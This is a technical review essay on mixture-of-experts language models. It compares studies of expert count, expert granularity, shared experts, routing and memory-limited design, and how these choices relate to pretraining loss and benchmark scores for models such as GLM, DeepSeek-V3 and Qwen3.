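The GLM series is consistent with both this view and its opposite. From GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, Z.ai more than doubled total parameters from 355 to 744 billion, raised active parameters from 32 to 40 billion, and adopted latent and sparse attention. Raschka thinks the larger parameter count probably explains much of the improvement. But GLM-5 scored only 2.0 points higher than GLM-4.7 on Epoch's index, at 146.6 against 144.6. GLM-5.1 then gained 3.3 points with no change in size or attention. Either the doubling mattered less than training, or it added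 capacity that Z.ai's first round of training hadn't used.

GLM-5.2 also kept the same size, with a small change to how its sparse attention selects tokens. Artificial Analysis scored it 11 points above GLM-5.1 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, in a post shared by alecco on Hacker News.

Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, scores 144.9 on Epoch's index. GLM-4.7, a leading open model from late 2025 with about ten times as many of each, had scored 144.6 two months earlier, so 35 billion parameters are enough to reach that level on this index. Size may still matter among the largest models. Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large as K2.6, scored 13 points higher on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but it also had a new architecture.

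Separating the two explanations would require pretraining base models of different sizes on the same data, giving them all the same later training, and checking whether larger models gain more from it. A series of releases can't provide this comparison because each company adjusts its training to each model.

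## Two thousand training runs that vary the number and size of experts

In *Slicing and Dicing*, published in May 2026, Li and colleagues ran the pretraining half of that comparison on a small scale. They trained more than 2,000 models on the same mixture of web text, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles, then compared the models' losses on held-out text. The models have 10 to 300 million active parameters and at most 6.6 billion total parameters. None went through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so later training can't explain any difference between them.

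### Separating the number of experts from their size

Within each active size, the number of experts that run always equals the granularity, so every model does the same feed-forward work per token. The team varied the two remaining settings: the granularity, from 1 to 64, and the number of experts in each layer, from 2 to 1,024.

The table shows a corner of the resulting grid. Each cell gives the sparsity factor, which in this design is also the ratio of feed-forward weights stored in the layer to those in a dense layer.

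| | 32 experts | 64 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity 2 (two run) | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Granularity 4 (four run) | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Granularity 8 (eight run) | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The number of experts increases from left to right along each row, and the size of each expert increases from bottom to top in each column. A diagonal step, such as from 32 experts at granularity 2 to 64 at granularity 4, keeps the stored weights constant but divides them among more, smaller experts. Filling in the whole grid makes it possible to separate the effect of having more weights from the effect of dividing them differently.

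### More stored parameters, lower loss

Adding experts of a fixed size lowered the loss, and so did enlarging a fixed number of experts. The loss was still falling at the highest sparsity factors in the study. The team tested factors up to 64 at every scale, but factors of 128 and above only in the group with 50 million active parameters. Only 4.6 million of those parameters are in the layers, and about 48 million are in the input embeddings and output matrix. At a factor of 128, the layers store 444 million parameters in total.

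In the grid's 64-expert column, reducing the number of experts that run from eight to four and then to two doubles the stored weights each time. It also cuts the number of combinations available to the router from 4.4 billion per layer to about 635,000 and then to 2,016. Loss still tended to fall, so the stored weights evidently mattered more here than a greater choice of combinations, a common explanation for why experts work.

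At the last step, from two half-width experts to a single full-width one, total parameters double again, but the loss rises instead of falling. Li and colleagues suggest that with only one expert running, each token updates the router's scores for that expert alone, so the router never learns to compare experts.

Experts also failed to help the smallest models, with no arrangement beating the dense model in the 10-million and 20-million groups. The team had given every model about 20 tokens of text per active parameter, which is only 200 million tokens for the smallest. At the listed batch size, that is roughly 190 updates, 50 of them in the warm-up phase, when the learning rate is still rising. Too little training had held these models back. When the team gave the 10-million models twenty times as much text and the 20-million models five times as much, models with experts beat the dense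 ones.

According to the paper's text, even poorly chosen arrangements often beat the dense model from 50 million active parameters upward. But an appendix table of repeated runs at 50 million lists a lower average loss for the dense model (5.38) than for one with 64 experts (5.70). The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which casts some doubt on the comparison with dense models at that scale. It casts less doubt on the trend among models with experts, which appears at several scales.

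### Cutting up a dense layer

Unlike a dense layer, a layer with experts divides the feed-forward network into separately weighted pieces and stores many pieces that don't run on a given token. Li and colleagues tested the effect of division alone by cutting a dense layer into two, four or eight equal pieces and running all of them on every token. In one version every piece had the same weight, and in the other a small learned function set the weights, as a router would. At every scale, the loss rose with the number of pieces.

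Division alone therefore doesn't produce the gain. The version with equal weights was unlikely to win, because the pieces of a dense layer add up to the same function as the whole layer, up to a constant factor. Dividing the layer this way can make training easier or harder, but it can't make the layer more expressive. The version with learned weights is a better test because it gives the model an ability that a dense layer lacks, and it also did worse.

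The remaining explanations are the extra stored weights and the selection that lets a model use them with little compute. The control can't separate these two, because a layer that runs all its pieces selects nothing. The columns of the grid help separate them, since loss fell as the range of choices shrank and the stored weights grew. Together, the control and the grid are good evidence that total parameters are the main cause of the improvement, at least at this scale and for pretraining loss.

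### How much computation experts save

Loss figures don't show how much the extra parameters reduce the training computation needed. Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured this reduction and called it efficiency leverage (EL). An EL of 2 means that the model with experts needs half the training computation to match a dense model.

They trained more than 300 models, starting from one that ran 2 of 64 routed experts plus a shared one and changing one feature at a time. When they kept two routed experts running and raised the number available from 2 to 256, the largest number gave the lowest loss at every budget. This result agrees with Li and colleagues, and it comes from models with tuned learning rates and much more text per parameter.

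From these runs they fitted a formula:

EL = Â^(α + β log G + γ(log G)²), where α = 1.23 − 0.0761 log C, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167

C is the training computation, and G is the paper's measure of granularity, which is half the value on the scale used here. Â is the share of experts that run, including shared ones, plus 0.0163. The paper doesn't give the bases of the logarithms, but its constants reproduce its predictions if the logarithm of C is base 10 and the logarithm of G is base 2. For a model that runs one expert in 32, with G = 12 and 10²² operations, the exponent is −0.444 − 0.419 + 0.215, or about −0.65. Â is 0.0476, so EL is 7.2.

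The same calculation for other shares shows how the benefit tapers off. The model in each row of this table stores about twice as many expert weights as the one in the row before.

| Share of experts that run | Predicted EL at 10²² operations | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3.6 | |
| 1/16 | 5.2 | 46% |
| 1/32 | 7.2 | 39% |
| 1/64 | 9.4 | 30% |
| 1/128 | 11.2 | 20% |

The added 0.0163 causes the slowdown and keeps EL below about 14 at this budget, however many experts a model stores. More training raises every value in the column, so with ten times the computation, the model that runs one expert in 32 would go from 7.2 to about 9. Granularity has a smaller effect. Increasing it from 4 to 24, on the scale used here, raises EL from about 5.3 to 7.2, and any value between 16 and 32 gives a result within 2% of the best.

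All of this assumes limited computation and unlimited memory. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) found that when memory is capped instead, using more experts slightly hurts performance.

Tian and colleagues tested the formula with Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. Each layer has 384 routed experts and runs 12 of them, plus a shared one, for each token. Ling-mini-beta matched a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model while using less than a seventh of the computation. Their losses ended within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

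This run tested whether the formula holds at larger scales, because it used roughly ten times as much computation as the largest runs behind the formula. At two bytes per weight, Ling-mini-beta takes up 35 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12 for the dense model. The average score combines large differences in both directions. Ling-mini-beta scored 16 points higher on a programming test, HumanEval-Plus, but 12 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The sevenfold reduction in computation at equal loss therefore does not apply to every ability.

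### How small an expert should be

All these studies support using more experts when memory allows, but they differ on the best expert size.

Krajewski and colleagues introduced granularity as a variable in 2024 and concluded that smaller experts always lower the loss. They trained over 100 models with granularities from 1 to 16, all storing 64 times the feed-forward weights of a dense layer, and added one term to the usual formula for loss:

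L = c + (g/Gᵞ + a)/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

G is granularity on the same scale as this section's other results, and the fitted values include g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1 and α = 0.115. As G grows, the new term g/Gᵞ shrinks toward zero. With these values, raising granularity from 1 to 16 lowers the loss as much as making the model 2.1 times larger, and raising it further can never match more than a 2.6-fold increase in size. In a timing test on a small model, granularity 8 gave better results than 16 for the same training time, because the router's extra work outweighed the gain.

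Tian and colleagues tested finer experts, up to a granularity of 32, and found that loss falls and then rises as granularity increases, with the lowest loss at about 24. When they weakened the penalty that balances the load among experts, the best granularity dropped to between 12 and 16, which suggests that the router limits how finely a layer can be divided.

Li and colleagues recommend much larger experts. Their best granularity barely depends on total parameters but rises with active ones:

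| Active parameters | Best granularity | Best granularity at high sparsity | Width of the best expert at high sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2 to 4 | 2 | 480 |
| 110 million | 4 to 8 | 4 | 432 |
| 300 million | 8 or more | 8 or more | 416 or less |

The last column, calculated from the published model dimensions, suggests a simpler pattern than the paper describes. In larger models, the best expert width is a smaller fraction of the dense layer's width, but it hardly changes in absolute terms. Three small model sizes are too few to establish a rule, though. If this one applied to DeepSeek-V3, its experts would be about 450 wide instead of 2,048, and the model would have to route between more than four times as many.

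Li and colleagues think the two studies disagree because Tian and colleagues tied granularity to the number of experts. That isn't very convincing, because Li and colleagues' own diagonal comparisons also tie them, keeping total and active weights fixed while the experts get smaller and more numerous. Differences in training are a more plausible reason. Tian and colleagues trained each model on over three times the compute-optimal amount of text, and chose the learning rate and batch size for each budget. Li and colleagues used 20 tokens per active parameter and a single learning rate for all their models. A router with more experts has more to learn, so longer and better-tuned training should favor finer experts.

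*Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025), from Nvidia and the Polish institute IDEAS NCBR, offers some support for this at larger scale. It reports that higher granularity improved both loss and benchmark scores in models with up to 56 billion total parameters, and that the benefit was most noticeable in longer training.

### Shared experts

DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 all have a shared expert. Qwen3 235B-A22B and gpt-oss-120b have none. The experiments are as divided as the companies.

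Li and colleagues tried shared experts with a half, a quarter and an eighth of the dense layer's width, and ran fewer routed experts to keep the computation equal. In every arrangement, results were the same as or slightly worse than those without a shared expert. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues had also found shared experts harmful when designing OLMoE, a model with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters.

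By contrast, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent and the University of Macau call shared experts essential in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*. (This Zhao is not the DeepSeek engineer.) They trained 446 models and fitted a formula with five inputs: total parameters, active parameters, training tokens, the number of experts that run, and the fraction of those experts that are shared. According to the formula, about seven experts should run and 31% of them should be shared, although anything from 13% to 31%, or one or two of the seven, is nearly as good.

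"Essential" is a strong word for shared experts' small effect on loss. With the published constants, the formula predicts that the best shared fraction lowers the loss by about 0.01 in a model with 250 million total parameters, compared with having no shared expert, and by about 0.001 in a model with a trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. The formula's average error on validation runs is 0.006, so it can't resolve an effect as small as the second. By the same formula, doubling total parameters from 500 billion to a trillion, with 32 billion active, would lower the loss by about 0.012, roughly eight times as much as the best shared fraction would.

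Tian and colleagues take a middle position on shared experts. They found that models without one usually had a slightly higher loss, and that the best fraction of shared experts among those that run fell from one in six to one in twelve as training budgets grew. They recommend using a single shared expert but treat the choice as secondary.

Li and colleagues suspect that the formula with five inputs fits one range of models too closely. Its twelve fitted constants are a fair reason for suspicion, but Zhao and colleagues did check it on models of up to 9 billion parameters, larger than any they had used for fitting. The studies also differ in training data, length of training and routing, any of which could shift an effect of one hundredth in either direction. The dispute hardly matters for explaining why one released model outscores another, because on all three accounts a shared expert could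 produce at most a tiny part of the gains between model generations.

### Balancing the load and dropping tokens

Li and colleagues compared dropless routing, which lets every token reach its chosen experts, with routing that caps the number of tokens each expert may take. Dropless routing gave a small, fairly consistent improvement, which disappeared with 1,024 experts per layer.

The runs also varied the load-balancing penalty and DeepSeek's adjustable bias for each expert. A very weak penalty with no bias did worst, and most other settings gave similar results up to about 128 experts. With several hundred experts, the bias began to hurt performance. Training adjusted it in steps of 0.001, the value DeepSeek uses. If a router's probabilities add up to one across 1,024 experts, the average probability is also about 0.001, so a single step can move an expert from rarely chosen to often chosen.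 DeepSeek-V3 scores each expert separately between 0 and 1, so the same step probably has a much smaller effect there.

Two other choices made little difference. Mixing large and small experts in one layer gave results between those of layers with only one of the two sizes. Tian and colleagues also kept total computation constant while shifting it between attention and the experts, and found nearly identical losses with attention's share anywhere from 20% to 50%. They varied the amount of attention but not its type, so the experiment didn't test whether newer kinds of attention help.

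### Models a hundred times larger

These experiments differ from current models even more in computation than in parameters. The largest runs by Li and colleagues took about 10¹⁹ operations each, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 300,000 times as many. How well a finding applies to current models depends on whether it describes the direction of an effect or a specific value.

The benefit of more total parameters is the finding most likely to hold. Both large studies found it, and Moonshot's sparsity experiment before Kimi K2 also supported it. The savings that Tian and colleagues measured grew with the budget, and their prediction held at ten times the computation of the runs they had fitted it to. DeepSeek-V3's sparsity factor of 32 is also well inside the tested range.

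The largest model in *Slicing and Dicing* was trained on less than one token for each parameter it stores, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22. The small models needed more text before experts helped them at all, so the experiments may understate what extra experts contribute in a fully trained model. But how much they contribute at that scale is uncertain. Tian and colleagues' formula predicts an EL of more than 11 at 10²⁴ operations for a model that runs one expert in 32, and nobody has trained a dense model to check.

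The best granularity changes with scale, so a company can't copy it from these papers. The experiment with 56 billion total parameters supports using finer experts in larger models, but it provides little evidence about very sparse models because 17 billion of those parameters, nearly a third, are active.

Findings of no effect are the riskiest to apply to larger models, because some problems appear only at scale. Li and colleagues saw little change when they removed a second penalty, which keeps the router's scores from growing too large. They kept it in their main runs anyway, because the instability it prevents generally appears above a billion active parameters. Shared experts or a particular balancing method could also help keep a large training run stable, and this benefit would not show up in a 300-million-parameter experiment.

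## Training under a fixed memory limit

In the experiments so far, adding experts of a given size lowered the loss but increased the memory each model needed. A company that has to fit its model onto a particular set of chips has a limit on total parameters. To add experts within that limit, it has to reduce something else, such as the number of layers, the width of the model or the width of each expert.

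### What new experts displace

To test this, Liew and colleagues combined seven model shapes with nine expert settings. The shapes range from 6 layers with vectors of 288 numbers to 16 layers with vectors of 1,024, and the settings from 2 of 32 experts running to 16 of 256. The models have about 30 million to 3 billion total parameters, not counting embeddings, and the team trained each one on 9 billion tokens. Every expert is a quarter as wide as the model's vectors, so two simple formulas give the sizes:

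- total parameters ≈ layers × width² × (4 + 0.75 × experts stored)
- active parameters ≈ layers × width² × (4 + 0.75 × experts run)

The 4 stands for attention's four matrices and the 0.75 for an expert's three narrow ones. The bracket in the first formula equals 100 with 128 experts and 196 with 256. Doubling the number of experts without adding memory therefore means cutting layers × width² almost in half, which reduces attention's parameter count by the same proportion.

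Total parameters alone explain 93% of the variation in loss across the grid (on a logarithmic scale), and active parameters alone explain 64%. Adding the sparsity factor to total parameters raises the figure to 98%. The final fitted law is

loss ∝ P^−0.052 × S^0.018 × E^0.005

where P is total parameters, S is the sparsity factor and E is the number of routed experts per layer. Doubling P lowers the loss by 3.5%, and doubling S raises it by 1.3%. Doubling E at the same sparsity factor raises it by only 0.35%, about as much as the loss varied between random seeds in the team's tests of expert size (0.4%).

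The table applies this law to the largest shape in the grid. It starts with 8 of 128 experts running, then shows two ways to double the number stored.

| | Layers × width | Experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 × 1,024 | 8 of 128 | 1.68 billion | 168 million | |
| Memory may grow | 16 × 1,024 | 8 of 256 | 3.29 billion | 168 million | 1.9% lower |
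| Memory is capped | 13 × 810 | 8 of 256 | 1.67 billion | 85 million | 1.6% higher |

In the second row, computation per token stays the same while memory nearly doubles, and extra experts always help in comparisons of this kind. In the third row, memory stays the same and computation per token falls by half. The same formula predicts both outcomes, so the two sets of experiments don't contradict each other.

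Making experts narrower is another way to fit more of them into the same memory. In a model with 18 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the team replaced 64 experts with 128 of half the width and ran 8 instead of 4, which left total and active parameters unchanged. The loss fell by 1%, then rose slightly with 256 and 512 still narrower experts. The penalty for extra experts therefore applies when their width stays in proportion to the model's.

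Liew and colleagues' design rule is to fill the available memory, run as many experts as the computation budget allows, and store no more experts than necessary. Their procedure tries different numbers of experts and ratios of width to depth. For each combination, it finds the largest model that fits in memory, raises the number of running experts until the limit on active parameters, and predicts the loss. Under the limits of Qwen3 235B-A22B, it suggests 83 layers, vectors of 5,312 numbers and 7 of 128 experts running. Alibaba's model has 94 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 8 of 128 experts running. (The paper prints the two shapes the wrong way round.)

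The law is a poor guide to the number of experts when total and active parameters are both capped. Under Qwen3's limits, it predicts a 0.2% lower loss for running 19 of 256 experts than for running 7 of 128, which goes against the advice to store few experts. One of the team's small tests gives that advice more support than the law does. It compared two eight-layer models, each with about 33 million total and 6.4 million active parameters. One ran 4 of 43 experts with vectors of 336 numbers, and the other ran 16 of 103 with vectors of 224. The second had a 2.2% higher loss, although the law predicts a slightly lower one.

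Both of those models are less sparse than any in the main grid, so the law may not extend to them. But the result also casts doubt on the paper's explanation that more experts hurt because they leave fewer active parameters, since both models had the same number of active parameters. The second model's attention matrices had less than half as many weights, and its vectors were a third narrower, so these reductions are a more likely cause.

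### A dense model of the same size

Liew and colleagues trained every model in the main grid on the same number of tokens, so a model with fewer active parameters also received less training computation. A company could instead spend the savings on more text. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, studied this option with 270 dense and expert models of up to 5 billion total parameters. Each expert is as wide as a dense feed-forward layer, and one runs per token. They fitted a single law to all the models:

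L = a Ê^δ N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b Ê^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

L is the final training loss, N the number of active parameters including embeddings, and D the number of training tokens. The constant c = 1.364 is again the minimum loss. Ê is an adjusted version of E, the number of experts per layer, which is 1 for a dense model:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + 1/(1/2.07 − 1/290)) + 1/290

The adjusted count starts at 2.07 for a dense model and levels off near 290, so that the law can describe both the overhead of having a few experts and the diminishing returns from having very many. The other eight symbols are fitted constants:

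| In the size term | In the data term |
|---|---|
| a = 35.91 | b = 35.98 |
| δ = −0.2285 | ω = 0.5529 |
| α = −0.1889 | β = −0.1775 |
| γ = 0.0098 | ζ = −0.0259 |

The first term of the law is the loss due to limited model size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The next table shows both for three models with 1.1 billion total parameters, at two training budgets. At equal computation, the model with four experts trains on about 2.6 times as many tokens as the dense one.

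| | Dense | 2 experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.1 billion | 709 million | 426 million |
| Size term | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| Data term at 10²⁰ operations | 0.539 | 0.482 | 0.418 |
| Loss at 10²⁰ operations | 2.594 | 2.585 | 2.579 |
| Data term at 10²¹ operations | 0.343 | 0.300 | 0.252 |
| Loss at 10²¹ operations | 2.398 | 2.402 | 2.413 |

The ranking reverses between the two budgets. At 10²⁰ operations, the models with experts do better because their extra training text more than makes up for having fewer active parameters. At 10²¹, all three models have trained on so much text that adding more helps less, and the dense model does better because it has more active parameters. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models of these sizes and confirmed that those with experts did better over a range of budgets around 10²⁰.

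The expert models also need less computation to run. The one with four experts uses 61% less per token than the dense model. Its KV cache is less than half as large, because it has 18 layers with vectors of 1,152 numbers, while the dense model has 26 layers with vectors of 1,664. Expert models therefore compare more favorably when the memory limit covers both the weights and the cache, especially with long contexts.

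The paper gives the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory, assuming 16-bit weights and a cache of 16,000 tokens:

| Training operations | 24 GB (one RTX 4090) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The more computation a developer has for a given amount of memory, the fewer experts the model should have. The bottom row is a bold extrapolation to almost 2,000 times the computation of the team's largest runs. These full-width experts also aren't equivalent to the narrow ones in current models, so the table doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 should have had 16 experts per layer.

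As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends using up to eight experts and multiplying the training tokens of a compute-optimal dense model by the number of experts. The resulting model should beat a dense one with the same total parameters, but the two no longer use equal training computation. Attention doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of experts, so the four-expert model in the example would need about 1.5 times as much training computation as the dense one.

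### Equal parameters, computation and text

The expert models' remaining advantage in this comparison is that they are trained on more text. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage too in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. (This Li is not the lead author of *Slicing and Dicing*.)

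They first searched for a good expert model design and chose one dense layer followed by expert layers with a shared expert. They also tuned the shape of the dense models. Then they varied the share of parameters that run on each token while holding total parameters and training computation constant. At 2 billion parameters, the best share was about 20%, and any share from roughly 15% to 48% beat the dense model.

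The team measured quality in bits per character, a measure similar to loss that gives the average information needed to encode each character of text, so lower is better. The best expert model scored 0.0064 lower than the dense model, a difference of about 1.3%. A dense model with 1.8 times as much training computation scored 0.0049 lower than the expert model.

This result favors experts more clearly than the law fitted by Ludziejewski and colleagues would suggest. At the same size and budget, that law predicts losses within 0.003 of each other for a dense model and models with two or four experts, which is less than its typical error. Expert design may explain the difference, because the winning model here ran 7 of 92 narrow experts plus a shared one, and Ludziejewski and colleagues expected narrower experts to increase the benefit.

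But the expert model trained on 299 billion tokens, 4.6 times as many as the dense model's 65 billion. To make the amount of text equal, Li and colleagues trained the expert models repeatedly on a limited set. In the strict version, every model trains on the same set as the dense baseline for as many passes as its computation budget allows, between 1.7 and 8.3 in the tests with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the loose version, each expert model trains twice on half as much distinct text.

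The strict version raised bits per character only slightly, and the paper reports that the expert models still outperformed the dense ones. Two passes over the text sometimes worked as well as fresh text, but at 7 billion parameters, more than two always reduced performance.

Benchmark scores are less favorable. The table shows four of the sixteen results for 7-billion-parameter models after instruction tuning. Both expert models activate 20% of their parameters.

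| Test | Dense | Experts, fresh text | Experts, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.3% | 32.9% | 24.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.3% | 15.5% | 11.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult mixed tasks) | 58.0% | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 36.0% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

With fresh text, the expert model beat the dense one on 12 of the 16 tests. With repeated text, it won only 4 and tied 1, and it scored at about chance on MMLU. The dense model had 1.9 times as much training computation and 130 billion distinct tokens against 68 billion, so this is not the strictly equal comparison described in the paper's title. A dense model with matching resources would probably have scored lower.

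There is therefore good evidence that experts help at equal memory and computation when there is enough fresh text. If text is also limited, the evidence comes mainly from loss. The best share of active parameters, 20%, is much higher than in most current models, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 5.5%. DeepSeek's choice could still be reasonable, because a lower share reduces the computation needed for each generated token, and the study did not count this saving after training.

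### Equal computation per token is not enough

Many comparisons of expert designs hold only computation per token constant. This is reasonable for dense models, since computation, active parameters and total parameters mostly rise together. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* that a fair comparison of expert models has to account for all three. Active parameters matter separately from computation because they determine how many weights the chips must read for each token.

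They trained more than 670 models, each with 288 routed experts per layer, of which eight run along with one shared expert. Three of the models need almost exactly the same training computation per token:

| Operations per token (billions) | Attention's share | Total parameters (billions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 1.9% | 5.28 | 2.125 |
| 3.03 | 0.5% | 9.90 | 2.102 |
| 3.01 | 0.2% | 10.02 | 2.226 |

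The second model is the best design if computation is the only consideration. But it needs almost twice as much memory as the first for an improvement of 0.023, so someone with limited memory might do better by enlarging the first.

The total parameter counts differ because the models do different shares of their computation in expert layers. For every expert weight used on a token, this design stores about 31 that are not used ((288 − 8)/(8 + 1) ≈ 31), while attention and dense layers use all their weights. By the paper's formula, expert layers account for about 30% of the first model's computation and about 60% of the other two's. Models with equal computation can also differ in active parameters, because part of attention's arithmetic uses no weights.

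Two designs can match on all three quantities and still differ in quality. The second and third models agree on each to within about 1%, yet their losses differ by 0.12, far more than the roughly 0.005 between repeated runs. The third devotes hardly anything to attention, and the team's fitted curves rise steeply as that amount approaches zero. The three-part constraint makes designs comparable in resource use, but their quality still has to be measured.

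A penalty similar to Liew and colleagues' appears here even though memory is not capped. Loss was lowest when total parameters were about 18 to 25 times active parameters, although this design allows a ratio of up to 32. With the number of experts fixed, a higher ratio means moving active weights out of attention and dense layers and into experts. Beyond a certain point, this shift raises loss more than the extra stored weights lower it.

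Wan and colleagues don't provide a design rule for a fixed memory limit. Their procedure calculates a total parameter count from a training budget, and they leave the reverse problem for later work. They also tested only one combination of total and active experts, and measured only pretraining loss.

### Constants and slopes

Experts can improve a scaling law by lowering its constant or raising its exponent, and the difference matters when researchers use small experiments to predict how large models will perform. If a model's error is A/N^α, where N is the number of active parameters, lowering the constant A by 10% lowers the error by 10% at every size. Raising the exponent α, which makes the line on a logarithmic graph steeper, gives an advantage that grows with size.

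Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives a mathematical upper bound on the error of an expert model. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

error ≲ N^(−2r/d) + N/n + R/n, where R = layers × sequence length × k × ln(eE/k)

Here n is the number of training examples, r measures how smooth the function to be learned is, and d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The first term is the error from a model that is too small, and the second is the error from fitting too many active weights to too few examples. The third is the error added by having to learn which k of E experts to use.

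The slope, 2r/d, is the same as for a dense model with N parameters. The number of experts enters only through the logarithm in R, so in this bound adding experts only worsens a constant. Going from 256 to 512 experts with eight active raises R by about 16%.

Under the paper's approximation theorem, adding experts can reduce the first term, because E replaces N. But ignoring constants, this helps only if a model has more experts than active parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has far fewer.

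A worst-case bound covers every way a router could assign tokens, including useless ones, so a trained model can do much better. Zoubeirou a Mayaki found this in small experiments. Loss rose with the routing term, as the theory suggests, until the pool held eight times as many experts as ran on each token, then fell with larger pools. With four experts running, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 reduced the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the gain to specialization, which the theory leaves out. Determining whether the constant or the slope changed would require repeating the comparison at several model sizes.

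The fitted law of Ludziejewski and colleagues allows both to change. Its exponents contain the number of experts through γ and ζ, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki uses the published values to work out the resulting slopes:

| | Dense | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with active parameters | 0.182 | 0.168 | 0.156 |
| Slope with training tokens | 0.197 | 0.234 | 0.265 |
| Slope with computation, when both grow optimally | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.098 |

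With more experts, the loss falls faster as training text increases and more slowly as active parameters increase. Ten times as much text cuts the data term of the loss by 36% in a dense model and by 46% in a model with 32 experts. When a developer increases text and active parameters together in the best proportion, these two effects nearly cancel, so adding experts changes almost only the constant in the scaling law.

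Liew and colleagues also found that only the constant changes. Letting the effect of the sparsity factor depend on total parameters didn't improve their fit. By contrast, the savings that Tian and colleagues measured grow with the training budget, which implies a change in slope. The two results may be compatible, because Liew and colleagues track loss against total parameters at a fixed number of tokens, while Tian and colleagues track it against computation and let memory grow. But for a model the size of Kimi K3, the percentage gain from experts should be roughly the same as in a small experiment if they change only the constant, and larger if they make the slope steeper.

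## Knowledge tests and reasoning tests respond to different counts

The experiments in the last two sections compared designs mostly by pretraining loss. A model can lower its average loss by recalling more names and dates, or by getting more steps of a calculation right. Suppose that extra experts lower the loss by 0.02 on 95% of tokens but raise it by 0.1 on the 5% that are steps in calculations. The average still falls by 0.014, so the design looks better even though the model is worse at arithmetic.

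Benchmark accuracy also differs from loss because one wrong step can ruin a long solution. On a ten-step problem, raising per-step accuracy from 93% to 95% raises the success rate from 48% to 60%.

A popular hypothesis links these differences to the two parameter counts. It holds that total parameters determine how much a model can remember, while the computation it does on each token determines how well it can reason. If so, the growth in total parameters in recent open models should mainly raise scores on tests of facts.

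### Equal loss, different reading scores

For *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple trained models with training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations. They define sparsity as the share of experts that stay idle on each token, S = (E − K)/E, where K of the model's E experts run. DeepSeek-V3's sparsity is (256 − 8)/256, or 97%. Their models range from 0% (dense) to 98%, where one expert in 50 runs (a sparsity factor of 50).

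With a fixed training budget and no limit on total parameters, the sparsest models always had the lowest loss. As sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones, so it could train on more text with the same computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five budgets, using a slightly different definition of sparsity.

When total parameters are fixed as well, there is a best sparsity, and it rises with the size of the model. Up to about 500 million total parameters, dense models were best at most budgets. A larger budget generally favored denser models, which agrees with the memory-limited results of Ludziejewski and colleagues. (The closing summary of *Parameters vs FLOPs* states the opposite about budgets, but its main analysis and appendix both report this direction.)

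The team then compared models with the same pretraining loss on other tasks. On tests of world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, loss predicted the error rate equally well at every sparsity. But sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss on SQuAD and CoQA, reading comprehension tests whose questions are about a passage in the prompt. Stored facts help little on these tests because the passage contains the answer. Abnar and colleagues suggest that the sparser models did worse because they do less computation per token, but they call this an intuition that needs more analysis, and in their appendix they describe the denser models' advantage as slight.

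If computation is the problem, writing out more reasoning should help. The team tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models. They varied the length of the worked examples in the prompt, which changed the length of the models' answers. Accuracy rose with length in every model, and it rose faster in the one expert model than in dense models with a similar number of active parameters. That comparison favors the expert model, though, because it stores several times as many weights as those dense models. Larger dense models also gained more from longer answers, so the steeper rise may only mean that the expert model was more capable to begin with.

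### Why experts might help memory more

An earlier, more mathematical form of the hypothesis appears in *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024), which proves two results about single-layer transformers, one on reasoning and one on memory.

The reasoning task was a simple graph problem, which was to decide from a list of connections between points whether a two-step path leads from one particular point to another. A dense model can solve it if its vectors are as wide as the number of points. A mixture-of-experts model needs nearly that width, however many experts it has. The experts come after attention, so they can use only the information that attention has put into one vector. If that vector is too narrow to hold the information the problem requires, no expert can recover what is missing.

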